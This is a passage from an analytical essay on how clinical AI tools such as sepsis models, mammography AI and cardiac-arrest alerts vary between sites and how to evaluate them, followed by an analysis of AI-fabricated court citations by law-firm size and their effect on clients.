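In Wong and colleagues' data, the model had its highest AUROC at MetroHealth, the safety-net hospital, and its lowest at the two academic hospitals. Errors are therefore not simply more common at hospitals that serve poorer patients.

Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at spotting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops during a complicated hospital stay. At MetroHealth, 60% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan.

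An earlier study supports the same conclusion. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the first version at nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 patient visits. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other conditions in a very sick patient.

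The figures for each hospital, which Patel and colleagues obtained from the researchers, make the link between sepsis rates and the tool's performance look less solid. AUROCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, and their correlation with the sepsis rate was −0.80. But two hospitals had sepsis rates of about 12%, well above the rest, and AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.56. Without those two, the correlation shrinks to about −0.2. The tool does seem to perform worse at hospitals with very high sepsis rates, but the sepsis rate explains little of the variation among the others.

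MetroHealth's high AUROC also doesn't mean its sickest patients are well served. Half of its visits lasted about five hours or less, and a model can easily give a low score to someone with a sprained ankle. At Mass General Brigham, the AUROC was 0.89 for all visits but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. A hospital that sees many minor cases will have a higher AUROC even if the model is no better at picking out sepsis among the patients its doctors are worried about.

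Using these studies to find out who is worst off has a more basic problem. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor ordered cultures and antibiotics. If a doctor missed the sepsis entirely, the patient was counted as not having it, and a correct alert would be counted as a false alarm. These patients would gain the most from an alert, and they are probably most common where care is weakest.

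### Hospitals that still run the old version

At all four systems, the second version beat the first on every measure. The first had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84, and between 7% and 14% of its alarms were correct when it caught 60% of cases. Yet in May 2025, 125 organisations still used the first version and 78 used the second, according to Epic figures reported by Dutta and colleagues. By August, according to Wong and colleagues, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second, and more than 100 organisations still used the first. Some have presumably switched since then.

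This matches the earlier example of two groups and one improving tool, where late adopters lose their advantage if they get an outdated version. The Houston hospitals in Ostermayer and colleagues' study turned on the first version in December 2022, about a month after Epic released the second, and used it throughout 2023. MetroHealth was running the second version by October 2023. MetroHealth and the Houston hospitals both serve many poor patients, so poverty alone doesn't explain which patients got the weaker model.

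Upgrading may also help small hospitals less. The first version used the same formula everywhere, so Wong and colleagues compared an untuned old model with a tuned new one, and some of the improvement may come from the tuning. Patel and colleagues note that Epic recommends tuning the second version on at least 35,000 visits. The two critical access hospitals at Mass General Brigham had 11,215 visits between them in five and a half months. At that rate, each would need about three years to collect enough data on its own. They didn't have to, because the system trained one model on about 250,000 visits to all its hospitals. An independent hospital of the same size couldn't pool visits this way, and none of these sepsis studies tested the model at one.

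### Counting patients or counting predictions

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the untuned second version on 31,951 visits to three Boston-area hospitals, where staff didn't see the alerts. It assessed the same scores in two ways, with a threshold of 25.

The researchers measured the tool's performance in two ways. First, they counted each patient once, using the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who had it and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. Then they checked, for each hour of a patient's stay, whether a high score in the past two hours was followed by sepsis in the next eight.

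| | Once per patient | Every hour |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alarms per correct alarm | 6 | 24 |

The first method makes the model look better because it ignores false alarms that come long before a patient develops sepsis. Most patients without sepsis also left within hours, so they had little time to trigger a false alarm. The second method is closer to what a nurse on the ward experiences.

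Tuning might explain part of the low hourly figure, since Dutta and colleagues' tuned model had an AUROC of 0.84 when they counted every prediction over the same eight-hour horizon. If so, hospitals that can't tune the model are missing a large improvement. But the two studies also calculated AUROC differently. Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them, which left out any accuracy the model gained by giving higher scores early in a stay, when most sepsis begins. Running the tuned and untuned models on the same patients and scoring them the same way would settle the question, but nobody has done this.

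The Boston results also cast doubt on silencing repeat alerts, a popular remedy for false alarms. Wong and colleagues recommend doing this, for example for eight hours after each alert. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated it, the AUROC fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing. Patients who later develop sepsis often trigger a false alarm early in their stay, and the silence that follows can block a later, correct one. In practice, the early alarm might make staff watch the patient more closely, which a simulation can't capture.

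### The same problem in X-rays and mammograms

Other tools vary between sites too. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) tested one product at its factory threshold on X-rays from 940 patients at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria. When it reported fluid around the lungs, it was right 14% of the time at one hospital and 89% at another. Much of that gap must arise because the share of patients with visible fluid ranged from 4% to 33%. But sensitivity, which doesn't depend directly on that share, also ranged from 69% to 91%, though some hospitals had few cases.

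In breast screening, an AI's results can differ between hospitals because of the X-ray machine. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) applied one commercial AI to 22,673 mammograms from six Swiss sites with three makes of machine. The median score was 3 for mammograms from Philips machines, compared with 10 for Siemens and 8 for GE. An executive at the company that makes the AI said it was trained mostly on images from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

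The best single threshold for all the mammograms was 23. Deciding alone at that threshold, the AI would have flagged about 90% of the cancers on Siemens and GE machines but only about two-thirds (23 of 35) on Philips machines. The best threshold for each machine was 37 for Siemens, 30 for GE and 16 for Philips. Using 16 would have caught four more of the Philips cancers but still missed eight. A woman at one of these sites was unlikely to know that the make of the machine affected her chance of a missed cancer, and a radiologist who moved between sites might be wrongly reassured by a low score.

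*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against expecting large differences everywhere. The study, conducted partly by Google researchers, tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past mammograms from five UK screening services. The AI performed well at all five, despite differences in their patients and working practices.

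Even so, its thresholds had to be raised. The researchers had set them using mammograms from 2016. When they ran the AI in the background at two London services in 2023, it would have called back 11.3% of women at one and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader called back 3.8% and 5.3%. The AI still ranked mammograms as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.98, but its scores had shifted. The team noticed after about two weeks and raised the thresholds, which brought the rates down to 6.7% and 10%. A service that wasn't monitoring the AI could have called back many healthy women for further tests.

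Suppliers can do some of this work. In another British study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, the developer used 10,000 past cases from each of two screening centres to choose a threshold that gave a suitable recall rate there. It said it would do the same before clinical use at any centre in the national programme. Choosing a threshold this way is much less work than tuning a sepsis model, and it would have prevented the jump in recalls in London if the cases were recent. It wouldn't necessarily have helped the Swiss women with Philips mammograms, because a centre can have a normal recall rate and still miss too many cancers. Detecting that problem requires following women for long enough to learn who had cancer.

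## Comparisons of sites that adopted with sites that did not

A hospital can know how often its sepsis alerts are right without knowing whether its patients do better because of them. To find out, researchers can compare patients at hospitals that installed a tool with patients at hospitals that didn't, or compare patients at the same hospital before and after it installed the tool. Either way, they see only AI's net effect, and they can easily credit AI with differences it didn't cause.

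The invented death rates below, per 1,000 patients, show how far the answers can diverge.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that adopted AI | 20 | 17 | −3 |
| Hospitals that did not | 30 | 28 | −2 |

After adoption, the hospitals with AI have 11 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients than the hospitals without it. But they already had 10 fewer before adoption, perhaps because they have more nurses or healthier patients. Deaths per 1,000 patients fell by 3 at the hospitals that adopted AI and by 2 at those that did not, so AI might have prevented 1 death per 1,000.

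Economists call this last calculation difference-in-differences. It removes lasting differences between hospitals and any trend they all share. It still gives the wrong answer if the adopters were already improving faster than the rest, or if they hired more staff in the month they started using the AI.

### Software that marked mammograms

Radiologists went through this two decades ago with computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram so that the radiologist can look at them again. US regulators approved it in 1998, and Medicare began paying for it in 2001.

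Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, followed 43 facilities in three US states from 1998 to 2002. Their data covered 429,345 mammograms from about 222,000 women and included which women were diagnosed with cancer within a year. Seven of the facilities installed computer-aided detection software during the study. The table shows the results for those seven.

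| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Women without cancer who got the all-clear (specificity) | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Cancers that the radiologist caught (sensitivity) | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| Positive mammograms that turned out to be cancer | 4.1% | 3.2% |

Biopsies also rose by about a fifth. The changes in sensitivity and in the number of cancers found could easily be due to chance, but the increase in false alarms could not. For every 10,000 women screened, the software produced about 300 more false alarms and found, at best, half an extra cancer.

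The 36 facilities without the software matter because a general shift towards caution among American radiologists could have raised false alarms everywhere. Across all 43 facilities, the AUROC was 0.87 with the software and 0.92 without it. The facilities that bought the software may have differed in other ways, but it's hard to think of a difference that would appear at the same time as the software and produce mainly false alarms.

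In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) found no benefit from the software in 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists at 66 facilities read between 2003 and 2009. This largely answers the reasonable objection that the earlier results came from early versions of the software, applied to film, and from radiologists who were still learning to use it. The extra false alarms had disappeared by then, and specificity was 91.6% with the software and 91.4% without it. Radiologists caught 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, and found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way.

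The most worrying result came from 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with the software and others without it. Their odds of catching a cancer were about half as high with the software (odds ratio 0.53, 95% CI 0.29 to 0.97). Each radiologist was compared with themselves, so differences in skill can't explain this, although the patients could have differed. The confidence interval is wide, so the true effect may be small. Still, the result is consistent with radiologists taking an unmarked area as a sign that nothing was there, as the students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment did with missing drug alerts.

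Some evidence favored the software. *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* (Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker, 2019) reviewed research on how clinics used it and described a general view that it improved detection somewhat. One study cited in the review, of 163,099 women on Medicare, linked the software to finding invasive cancers at an earlier stage and to more diagnoses of ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells in the milk ducts that may never become dangerous. Another Medicare study found no clinically significant change in stage. Some women may have benefited, but nobody has shown that clearly, while the early false alarms are well documented. On this evidence, women whose clinics didn't buy the software mostly avoided harm.

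Use of the software still grew, from 3.6% in 2001 to 60.5% in 2006 in the larger of those Medicare samples. Masud and colleagues report that Medicare paid about $7 per image for it and private insurers paid more than $20, while a practice got nothing extra for having a second radiologist read the mammogram. Yet in a survey of 257 radiologists, most of whom had no second reader, 74% thought a second human reader improved cancer detection and only 55% thought the software did.

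The fee therefore seems to have led radiologists to choose the option they trusted less. This fits the prediction by Fooken and colleagues that providers will support tools that don't replace the reports they are paid for. Convenience probably contributed too, since a second reader takes more of a practice's time. Medicare spent $33.7 million on the software for screening in 2008, when 91% of digital mammography practices used it. In 2016, a year after Lehman and colleagues' study, 92% did.

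### Computerised ordering in three children's hospitals

The mammography software had disappointing results in both large studies, while results for computerised order entry varied much more. With order entry, doctors type orders for drugs and tests into a computer instead of writing them by hand, and the computer can then check doses and warn of interactions. Many later decision-support tools reach doctors through this system, though it isn't AI itself.

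Three American children's hospitals bought such systems from the same company, Cerner, and compared deaths before and after.

| Hospital | Patients compared | Period before | Period after | Deaths before | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | Children transferred in for specialist care | 13 months | 5 months | 2.80% | 6.57% |
| Seattle | All children in intensive care | 13 months | 13 months | 4.22% | 3.46% |
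| Stanford | Whole hospital, except obstetrics | Nearly 7 years | 18 months | 1.01% | 0.72% |

Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) reported the Pittsburgh result in *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System*. Of the 548 children who arrived after the change, 36 died. About 15 would have died at the old rate, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference. After the researchers adjusted for other risk factors, the odds of death were still about three times as high as before.

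They thought the cause was lost time. Before the change, staff could order drugs while a critically ill child was still on the way. The new system wouldn't accept orders until the child had arrived and a clerk had registered them. An order that used to take seconds with a pen now took a minute or two and around ten clicks, which kept a doctor away from the bed. The hospital had also moved its drugs to a central pharmacy, so nurses could no longer take urgent ones from a nearby supply.

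Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues (2006), in *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation*, found no such increase in Seattle, where deaths fell slightly, possibly by chance. Longhurst, Parast and colleagues (2010) reported a 20% fall in adjusted deaths at Stanford, in *Decrease in Hospital-wide Mortality Rate After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System*. They estimated that 36 fewer patients died over 18 months than expected.

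The dispute has been about whether the software or the way Pittsburgh installed it was to blame. Pittsburgh switched over within a week. Unlike Seattle, it had no ready-made order sets for intensive care, which let a doctor order a standard bundle of treatments at once. The pharmacy change alone could have delayed treatment even if doctors had kept writing orders by hand. The season may also have mattered, because the five months after Pittsburgh's switch ran through the winter, when children's respiratory infections peak.

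These objections make it impossible to say how many of the deaths the software caused. But they don't rule out the software as a cause, because the registration rules and slow order screens were part of what the hospital had installed. If anything, the dispute supports the broader conclusion that the same product can be harmful or harmless depending on how a hospital fits it into its work.

Stanford's result needs as much caution as Pittsburgh's, because it compares 18 months with a period that began in 2001, and children's hospitals improved in many ways over those years. A difference-in-differences study would have compared the change in deaths with the change at similar hospitals that kept paper orders, but none of the three studies had such a comparison group.

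Children at hospitals that hadn't yet adopted order entry were therefore probably spared harm in 2002, but may have missed a benefit by 2009. In the earlier example of two groups and one improving tool, the late group gained because the tool got better. Here, the hospitals that waited could also learn how to install order entry.

### National comparisons of hospitals with and without AI

Most of the newer research on AI compares hospitals nationally, and it is weaker than the mammography studies because hospitals that adopt AI differ so much from those that don't. The most direct evidence on outcomes is mixed. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a 2026 review, describes a study that tracked 70 Medicare quality indicators from 2022 to 2025. Hospitals with AI showed better trends in pneumonia deaths and hospital-acquired conditions, but worse trends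 in readmissions and in following the recommended steps for treating sepsis.

A September 2026 analysis of 6,166 US hospitals reached a different result for sepsis care. Such disagreement is unsurprising because, with 70 indicators, three or four would appear to differ by chance at the usual 5% significance level even if AI affected none of them. Also, a hospital that "uses AI" may use it only to schedule nurses, which would hardly affect how quickly a patient with sepsis gets antibiotics.

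*AI Adoption and Hospital Performance* (Aydin, Agac and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much hospitals that adopted AI differ from those that did not. It uses a 2022 survey to score 2,979 hospitals by how many of five AI uses they had, such as automating routine tasks or predicting demand. Among hospitals in the same size band, those with all five uses spent 1.62 times as much in total as those with none. This ratio is exp(0.483), where 0.483 is the regression coefficient for total spending on a logarithmic scale.

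| Hospitals with all five AI uses, compared with hospitals of similar size with none | Difference |
|---|---|
| Total spending | +62% |
| Payroll | +54% |
| Inpatient admissions | +63% |
| Total days that inpatients spent in hospital | +11% |

Aydin and colleagues describe the higher admissions as a link between AI and efficiency. AI is very unlikely to have caused much of a difference this large, especially in 2022. More probably, the hospitals that bought AI were already busy and well funded.

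Judging by the last two rows, the average stay was also about a third shorter at the hospitals with the most AI. A hospital that admits many people for a night or two will tend to have a lower death rate per admission than one whose patients stay for weeks, even if both treat patients equally well. Adjusting for bed numbers alone wouldn't remove this difference.

Other differences are harder to adjust for because they are regional. *The landscape of AI implementation in US hospitals*, a study by Hwang and colleagues in *Nature Health*, mapped predictive AI at more than 3,500 hospitals. The best predictor of adoption was how well a hospital could exchange data with others, according to *What a New Study on AI Adoption in US Hospitals May Tell* (2026), a commentary from the data analysis company Cytel. Hospitals in areas short of health workers were less likely to adopt.

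*AI Implementation in U.S. Hospitals*, apparently an earlier version of the same work, covered 3,092 hospitals and classified more than 67% of AI implementation as misaligned with needs such as shortages of doctors and nurses. It also found that the factors driving adoption vary by region, so an adjustment that works in one state may fail in another.

The clustering is concerning in itself, and it agrees with Tudor Hart's inverse care law. It also undermines attempts to link AI with hospital quality, which the researchers examined using Medicare's scores for 2023 to 2025. If hotspots have more doctors, their hospitals could score better even if all their AI were useless. *Telehealth Scale and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Tiers Across Clinical and Operational Domains* illustrates the same difficulty. In its data on 6,173 hospitals, the volume of remote consultations was the strongest predictor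 of high AI adoption, probably because both depend on good computer systems and staff who can run them. Those systems might help patients in many ways that don't involve AI.

The distance figures from the 6,166-hospital analysis have the same weakness. The analysis put 114.6 million people, about a third of the US population, more than 30 minutes from a hospital with AI. These people are probably at a disadvantage, since hospitals with AI tend to be large and well equipped, but the distances don't show how much of that disadvantage comes from the lack of AI.

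Selection could explain all of these national results, whether they favor hospitals with AI or those without, so they don't establish whether patients at hospitals without AI missed a benefit or avoided harm. Studies could check for selection by including an outcome that AI could hardly affect, such as infections after an operation for which the hospital had no AI tool. If hospitals with AI had the same advantage on that outcome, something else about them would explain their better results.

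The comparison is also getting harder to make. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* reports that 81% of US hospitals used some kind of AI by 2025, and that the share using generative AI had risen from 32% to 77% in a year. The remaining 19% are likely to be unusual in many respects, so they make a poor comparison group. In future studies, researchers will have to find out which tools a hospital uses and in what share of cases.

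### Hospitals that get the same tool at different times

A better design compares hospitals that adopt the same tool on different dates. Each hospital's results before adoption serve as its baseline, and hospitals still waiting for the tool show what would have happened without it.

*AI-based clinical decision support systems for antibiotic therapy in common adult infections*, a systematic review, describes a 2022 study by Dean and colleagues that used this approach to evaluate software that guides pneumonia treatment in emergency departments. The software uses data from the patient's record to advise on diagnosis, antibiotics and whether the patient needs a hospital bed. Sixteen US community hospitals introduced it in stages, and the study covered 6,848 patients. After adjustment, the odds of dying within 30 days were 38% lower once a hospital had the software (95% confidence interval 21%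 to 51%), and the reduction was consistent across groups of hospitals.

Doctors used the software in 67% of eligible cases, which is the adoption rate *a* in the four-quantity count. This rate wasn't available from the hospital surveys. The fall in deaths is an average over all patients, including the third whose doctors didn't use the software, so the effect on patients whose doctors did use it could be larger.

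The steps that might have saved those lives improved less than the death rate. The share of patients who got the recommended antibiotics rose from 83.5% to 90.2%, and the first dose came after 151 minutes instead of 159. It's doubtful that these changes could cut the odds of death by more than a third. Doctors also sent home 47% of patients, up from 29%, with little change in how many needed a hospital bed within a week. The software may have given doctors the confidence to send low-risk patients home. But milder pneumonia in the later period could also explain the change, and the adjustment may not have fully accounted for that.

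Even so, the selection bias that undermines the national comparisons is a much smaller problem here, because all 16 hospitals eventually got the tool. Patients at the hospitals that had to wait were probably worse off for the delay, and these were ordinary community hospitals.

### A cardiac-arrest alert in Korean secondary hospitals

The same question arises for hospitals with fewer resources. Many large hospitals have a rapid response team, which rushes to patients on ordinary wards who are getting dangerously worse. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) describes an evaluation by Nahass and colleagues of an AI alert that summons such a team automatically. The team went out more often and fewer inpatients died. A hospital that can't afford a team can't copy this, and in Japan only 2% of small hospitals had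 one of these teams.

*Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI alert that was not paired with a response team. Three secondary hospitals in South Korea, a tier below the large specialist centres, introduced software called DeepCARS on different dates. It uses four routine vital signs to estimate a ward patient's risk of cardiac arrest in the next 24 hours, and alerts the nurse and doctor when the score reaches 90. The hospitals hired no extra staff and did not require anyone to respond to alerts. The study therefore avoids a problem with some earlier studies of AI warnings, in which hospitals expanded their response teams at the same time as they introduced the warnings.

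The researchers compared 70,933 admissions before the software with 93,828 after it. After adjustment, cardiac arrests on the wards were 21% lower (95% confidence interval 4% to 35%) and deaths in hospital were 15% lower (10% to 21%). Patients also went home about half a day sooner. Four of the nine authors work for VUNO, the company that makes the software.

The published counts allow a closer look at where the improvement came from.

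| Per 1,000 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrests on the ward | 1.44 | 1.15 |
| Arrests that ended in death or severe brain damage | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Arrests after which the patient recovered fairly well | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Patients with sepsis | 43 | 56 |
| Deaths among patients with sepsis | 4.2 | 3.7 |

Arrests fell by about one for every 3,500 admissions, and the whole reduction was in arrests that patients survived in fairly good condition. Arrests with the worst outcomes were as common as before. The reduction could still reflect a real benefit if the alerts helped staff treat the most easily saved patients before their hearts stopped. But this pattern means that preventing arrests, the software's purpose, can't account for much of the 15% fall in deaths.

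Earlier treatment of other patients might account for the rest. After an alert, patients reached critical care about 16 hours sooner than before and got stronger antibiotics about 3 hours sooner, but both differences could be due to chance. The death rate among patients with sepsis fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%, but many more patients were counted as having sepsis once the software was in use. If some of them had milder infections that staff would previously have missed, the rate would fall even without better care. As a share of all admissions, sepsis deaths fell by only about 12%.

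Changes over time are the other possible explanation. The "before" period began in January 2022, just before South Korea's largest wave of Covid-19. The "after" period ran to June 2025 and included a long walkout by trainee doctors at the country's big hospitals, which changed where people went for care. All three hospitals had the software by early 2024, so after that there was no hospital without it to compare them with. Kim and colleagues did not adjust for calendar year in their main analysis.

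A second analysis compared similar patients in the same hospital and year. Deaths were 29% lower with the software. Arrests were 27% lower, but the interval ran from a 60% reduction to a 32% increase, so this analysis alone couldn't show that the software prevents them.

The researchers also calculated an E-value, which measures how strong a hidden factor would need to be to explain a result away. For a risk ratio *R* above 1, the E-value is *R* + √(*R*(*R* − 1)), and a ratio below 1 is inverted first. The E-value for deaths in the second analysis is 2.17. Applying the formula to the main result of 0.85 gives about 1.6, so to explain that result away, a hidden factor would need risk ratios of at least about 1.6 with both the period and death. Covid might be linked that strongly, but a condition that affects a minority of patients would need even stronger links.

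Some of the fall in deaths may also be due to transfers, since an early warning is a good reason to move a patient to a bigger hospital and the study counted deaths only in these three. All ward staff also had training before the launch in how to respond to high-risk patients, which may have reduced deaths whether or not they looked at the score.

The software and the training together probably did some good, and patients at similar hospitals without them probably missed a modest benefit, though its size is very uncertain. The results give no evidence that these patients avoided any harm, but the study didn't count false alarms or the treatment that followed them. A stronger study would introduce the software at many secondary hospitals in random order and follow their patients after transfer. This would cost far less than building a rapid response team in each hospital.

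## Incident records, and who pays for an error

Comparisons between sites estimate AI's average effect, so they can't identify the people it harmed. Incident records sometimes can, because each entry describes a particular error. The fullest records come from courts. When a lawyer cites a case that an AI model invented, the opposing lawyer has good reason to look it up, the judge can look it up too, and the judge's response is usually public.

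### Fabricated citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database called *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on false material from generative AI, usually citations to cases that don't exist. He had found 2,334 such decisions by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

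In October 2025, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn used the database to find out which American lawyers were making these mistakes. For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, she looked up the lawyers in 114 US cases and the size of the 129 firms or offices they worked for. Half (50.4%) were solo practices and 39.5% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Eleven were larger firms and two were government offices. She excluded 160 other cases in which people represented themselves.

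A year later the US total was several times larger, but the mix was almost the same. The 2026 figures below come from the legal data company Vaquill (2026), which counted the entries in Charlotin's database.

| US cases | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People representing themselves | 160 | 885 |
| Lawyers | 114 | 587 |
| Share representing themselves | 58% | 60% |

Even in court, it can be hard to establish that AI caused an error. The database lists the AI tool as "implied" in 321 of the 587 lawyer cases and as "unidentified" in another 145. In December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two fictitious citations in a criminal appeal. The lawyer couldn't explain them but denied using generative AI to write the section they appeared in, and the court didn't decide where they came from. A commercial incident tracker still listed the case as an AI failure, according to Newsroom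 America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026).

### What happened to the clients

The Nebraska court referred the lawyer for possible discipline. It also struck the arguments that relied on the fictitious cases, so the lawyer's client, who was appealing a criminal case, lost part of the appeal.

Other clients lost their cases. Fortune (2026) describes an Alabama family whose appeal in a trust dispute ended because their lawyer had cited cases that don't exist. The lawyer can still file in that court if another lawyer signs off. In *Flycatcher*, a New York trademark case, the lawyer kept filing unchecked AI-generated material after warnings from the judge. National Law Review reports that the judge entered a default judgment against the client, who lost without a ruling on who was right.

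Clients are sometimes at fault too. In *Couvrette*, an Oregon case, two lawyers had to pay about $110,000 in fines and fees. The judge also dismissed their clients' claims for good because, according to NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026), the evidence suggested that a client had taken part in the misconduct. In *LeTennier*, a New York appeal, the court fined the client $2,500 for pursuing a frivolous appeal, not for the fake citations, according to New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*.

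Cases like these attract attention because they are severe, and I know of no count of how often clients lose this way. Most penalties for lawyers are mild. Of the 587 lawyer cases, Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 and a sum of money in 158, with a median of $3,000. More than half the cases had neither.

When a court penalizes a lawyer for fake citations, the money goes to the court or the opponent. A client who wants compensation generally has to sue the lawyer for malpractice and prove that the original case was winnable. Opponents do better when they can show what the fake citations cost them. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that in one Illinois case, a firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that found the fakes. Judges don't get back the time they spend on fake citations, and a Texas judge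 complained that her court, one of the busiest in the country, had little to spare. The lost time also delays people waiting for rulings in unrelated cases, including those whose own lawyers never use AI.

### Do small firms make more of these errors?

Solo lawyers and small firms made up 90% of the firms in Pfefferkorn's sample, but they also make up a large part of the profession. To know whether they err more often, we need to compare their share of the incidents with their share of the work.

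Small firms' share of incidents is best compared with their share of lawyers, which is a better guide to their share of the work than their share of firms. The usual statistic, that 95% of US law firms have 20 lawyers or fewer (Above the Law, 2015), would make the small firms' share of incidents look unremarkable. It is misleading because it counts a firm with 1,000 lawyers the same as a solo practice.

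The best recent breakdown I found covers only California. According to the State Bar of California's *Bar Brief 3*, 21% of the state's lawyers work alone and 37% work in firms. Of those in firms, 42% are in firms of 2 to 10 lawyers, 21% in firms of 11 to 50, and the rest in larger ones. The next table compares these figures with Pfefferkorn's, leaving out her two government offices. It gives some figures as ranges because California's 11-to-50 group includes firms on both sides of her cut-off of 25.

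| Size of practice | Share of firms with incidents | Share of lawyers in private practice (California) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | 51% | 36% | 1.4 |
| 2 to 25 lawyers | 40% | 27–40% | 1.0–1.5 |
| More than 25 lawyers | 9% | 24–37% | 0.2–0.4 |

If the rest of the country resembles California, a lawyer in a practice of 25 or fewer is roughly three to six times as likely to appear in the sample as a lawyer in a larger firm. Solo lawyers are not much more likely to appear than other lawyers in small practices, and may be no more likely. Carson and Park, in *The Lawyer Statistical Report*, found that 49% of American lawyers in private practice worked alone in 2005, and that older national figure gives a ratio of about 1.05 for solo lawyers.

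The gap between small and large firms might still have nothing to do with carelessness. Many lawyers at large firms negotiate deals and never go to court, and several of them may work on one brief. If large-firm lawyers file a third to a sixth as many court papers per lawyer as small-firm lawyers do, both groups have the same error rate per filing. The gap would also shrink if small firms used AI for a larger share of their filings.

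So the figures show only that lawyers in small practices are probably more likely to be caught with fake citations. Nobody knows whether their AI-assisted filings are more likely to contain them. To find out, someone would have to count AI-assisted filings by firm size. In 2009, the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, surveyed lawyers in recently closed civil cases, and nearly half replied. A similar survey today could cover firm size and AI use in each case.

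Pfefferkorn also found that the plaintiff's lawyers were responsible in 64 cases and the defendant's in 35. This comparison has a better base rate than the other results, because most lawsuits have both a plaintiff's side and a defendant's side. Without a real difference between them, the two numbers should be similar, and chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Plaintiffs suing a company or an employer often hire small firms, so the gap fits the idea that clients of small firms face more risk. But companies can also afford lawyers who check every citation, so plaintiffs' errors may be caught more often.

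Opposing lawyers sometimes miss fake citations. ABA Journal quotes a Minneapolis court that found it "troubling" that a lawyer hadn't checked an opponent's citations, which turned out to be fictitious. When neither side has much time or money, more fakes probably go unnoticed, and those cases never enter the database. Large firms also file them. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* mentions that Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the most prestigious firms in New York, was recently caught doing so.

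Lack of money can also make checking harder. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, the lawyers said they used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases. People who represent themselves often have no subscription and no professional to catch the error. In the four-quantity count, *m* is close to 1 for them unless they can check the AI's work themselves.

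Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had GPT-5 check the citations by searching legal databases and the web. It caught every citation to a nonexistent case and 84% of the citations to real cases that didn't support the point they were cited for. But it caught only 18% of wrong page references, because free databases often lack the official page numbers. Canada has a free national database of court opinions, so a Canadian without a lawyer can at least check that a case exists.

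### Fewer cases, but perhaps not fewer for everyone

The number of new cases in Charlotin's database fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, though some recent decisions may not have reached him yet. Meanwhile, AI use in court seems to be growing. The Decoder describes a study of 1,600 federal complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, in which an AI-text detector flagged 1% of those from 2023, 10.5% of those from 2025 and 18% of those from early 2026. If use kept rising through the year, detected fakes per AI-written filing must have fallen considerably.

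Charlotin told Robert that he mostly credits better AI models. People on free versions may have benefited less. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of free ChatGPT models. The early GPT-4o models did much better than GPT-3.5, but the later GPT-5.1 did worse again, and 6.6% of its citations were false. Newer models have replaced it, so the current rate could be much lower. Still, the people least able to check citations probably tend to use the cheapest tools, much like the hospitals that ran an outdated sepsis model.

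The database also can't record the benefits people miss when professionals don't use AI. If a lawyer who doesn't use AI overlooks a precedent that would have won the case, the opponent has no reason to mention it and the judge may never know. Clients of lawyers who avoid AI will look safe in any list of AI incidents, however many cases they lose unnecessarily.

### Why medical records of AI errors are thin

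Medicine has no equivalent of the opposing lawyer who checks a court filing for errors. If software fails to flag a patient's sepsis, the patient has no easy way to learn that it should have, and a death from sepsis looks much the same whether or not software missed the condition. Medical records are also private, so outsiders can't search them for errors the way Charlotin searches court decisions.

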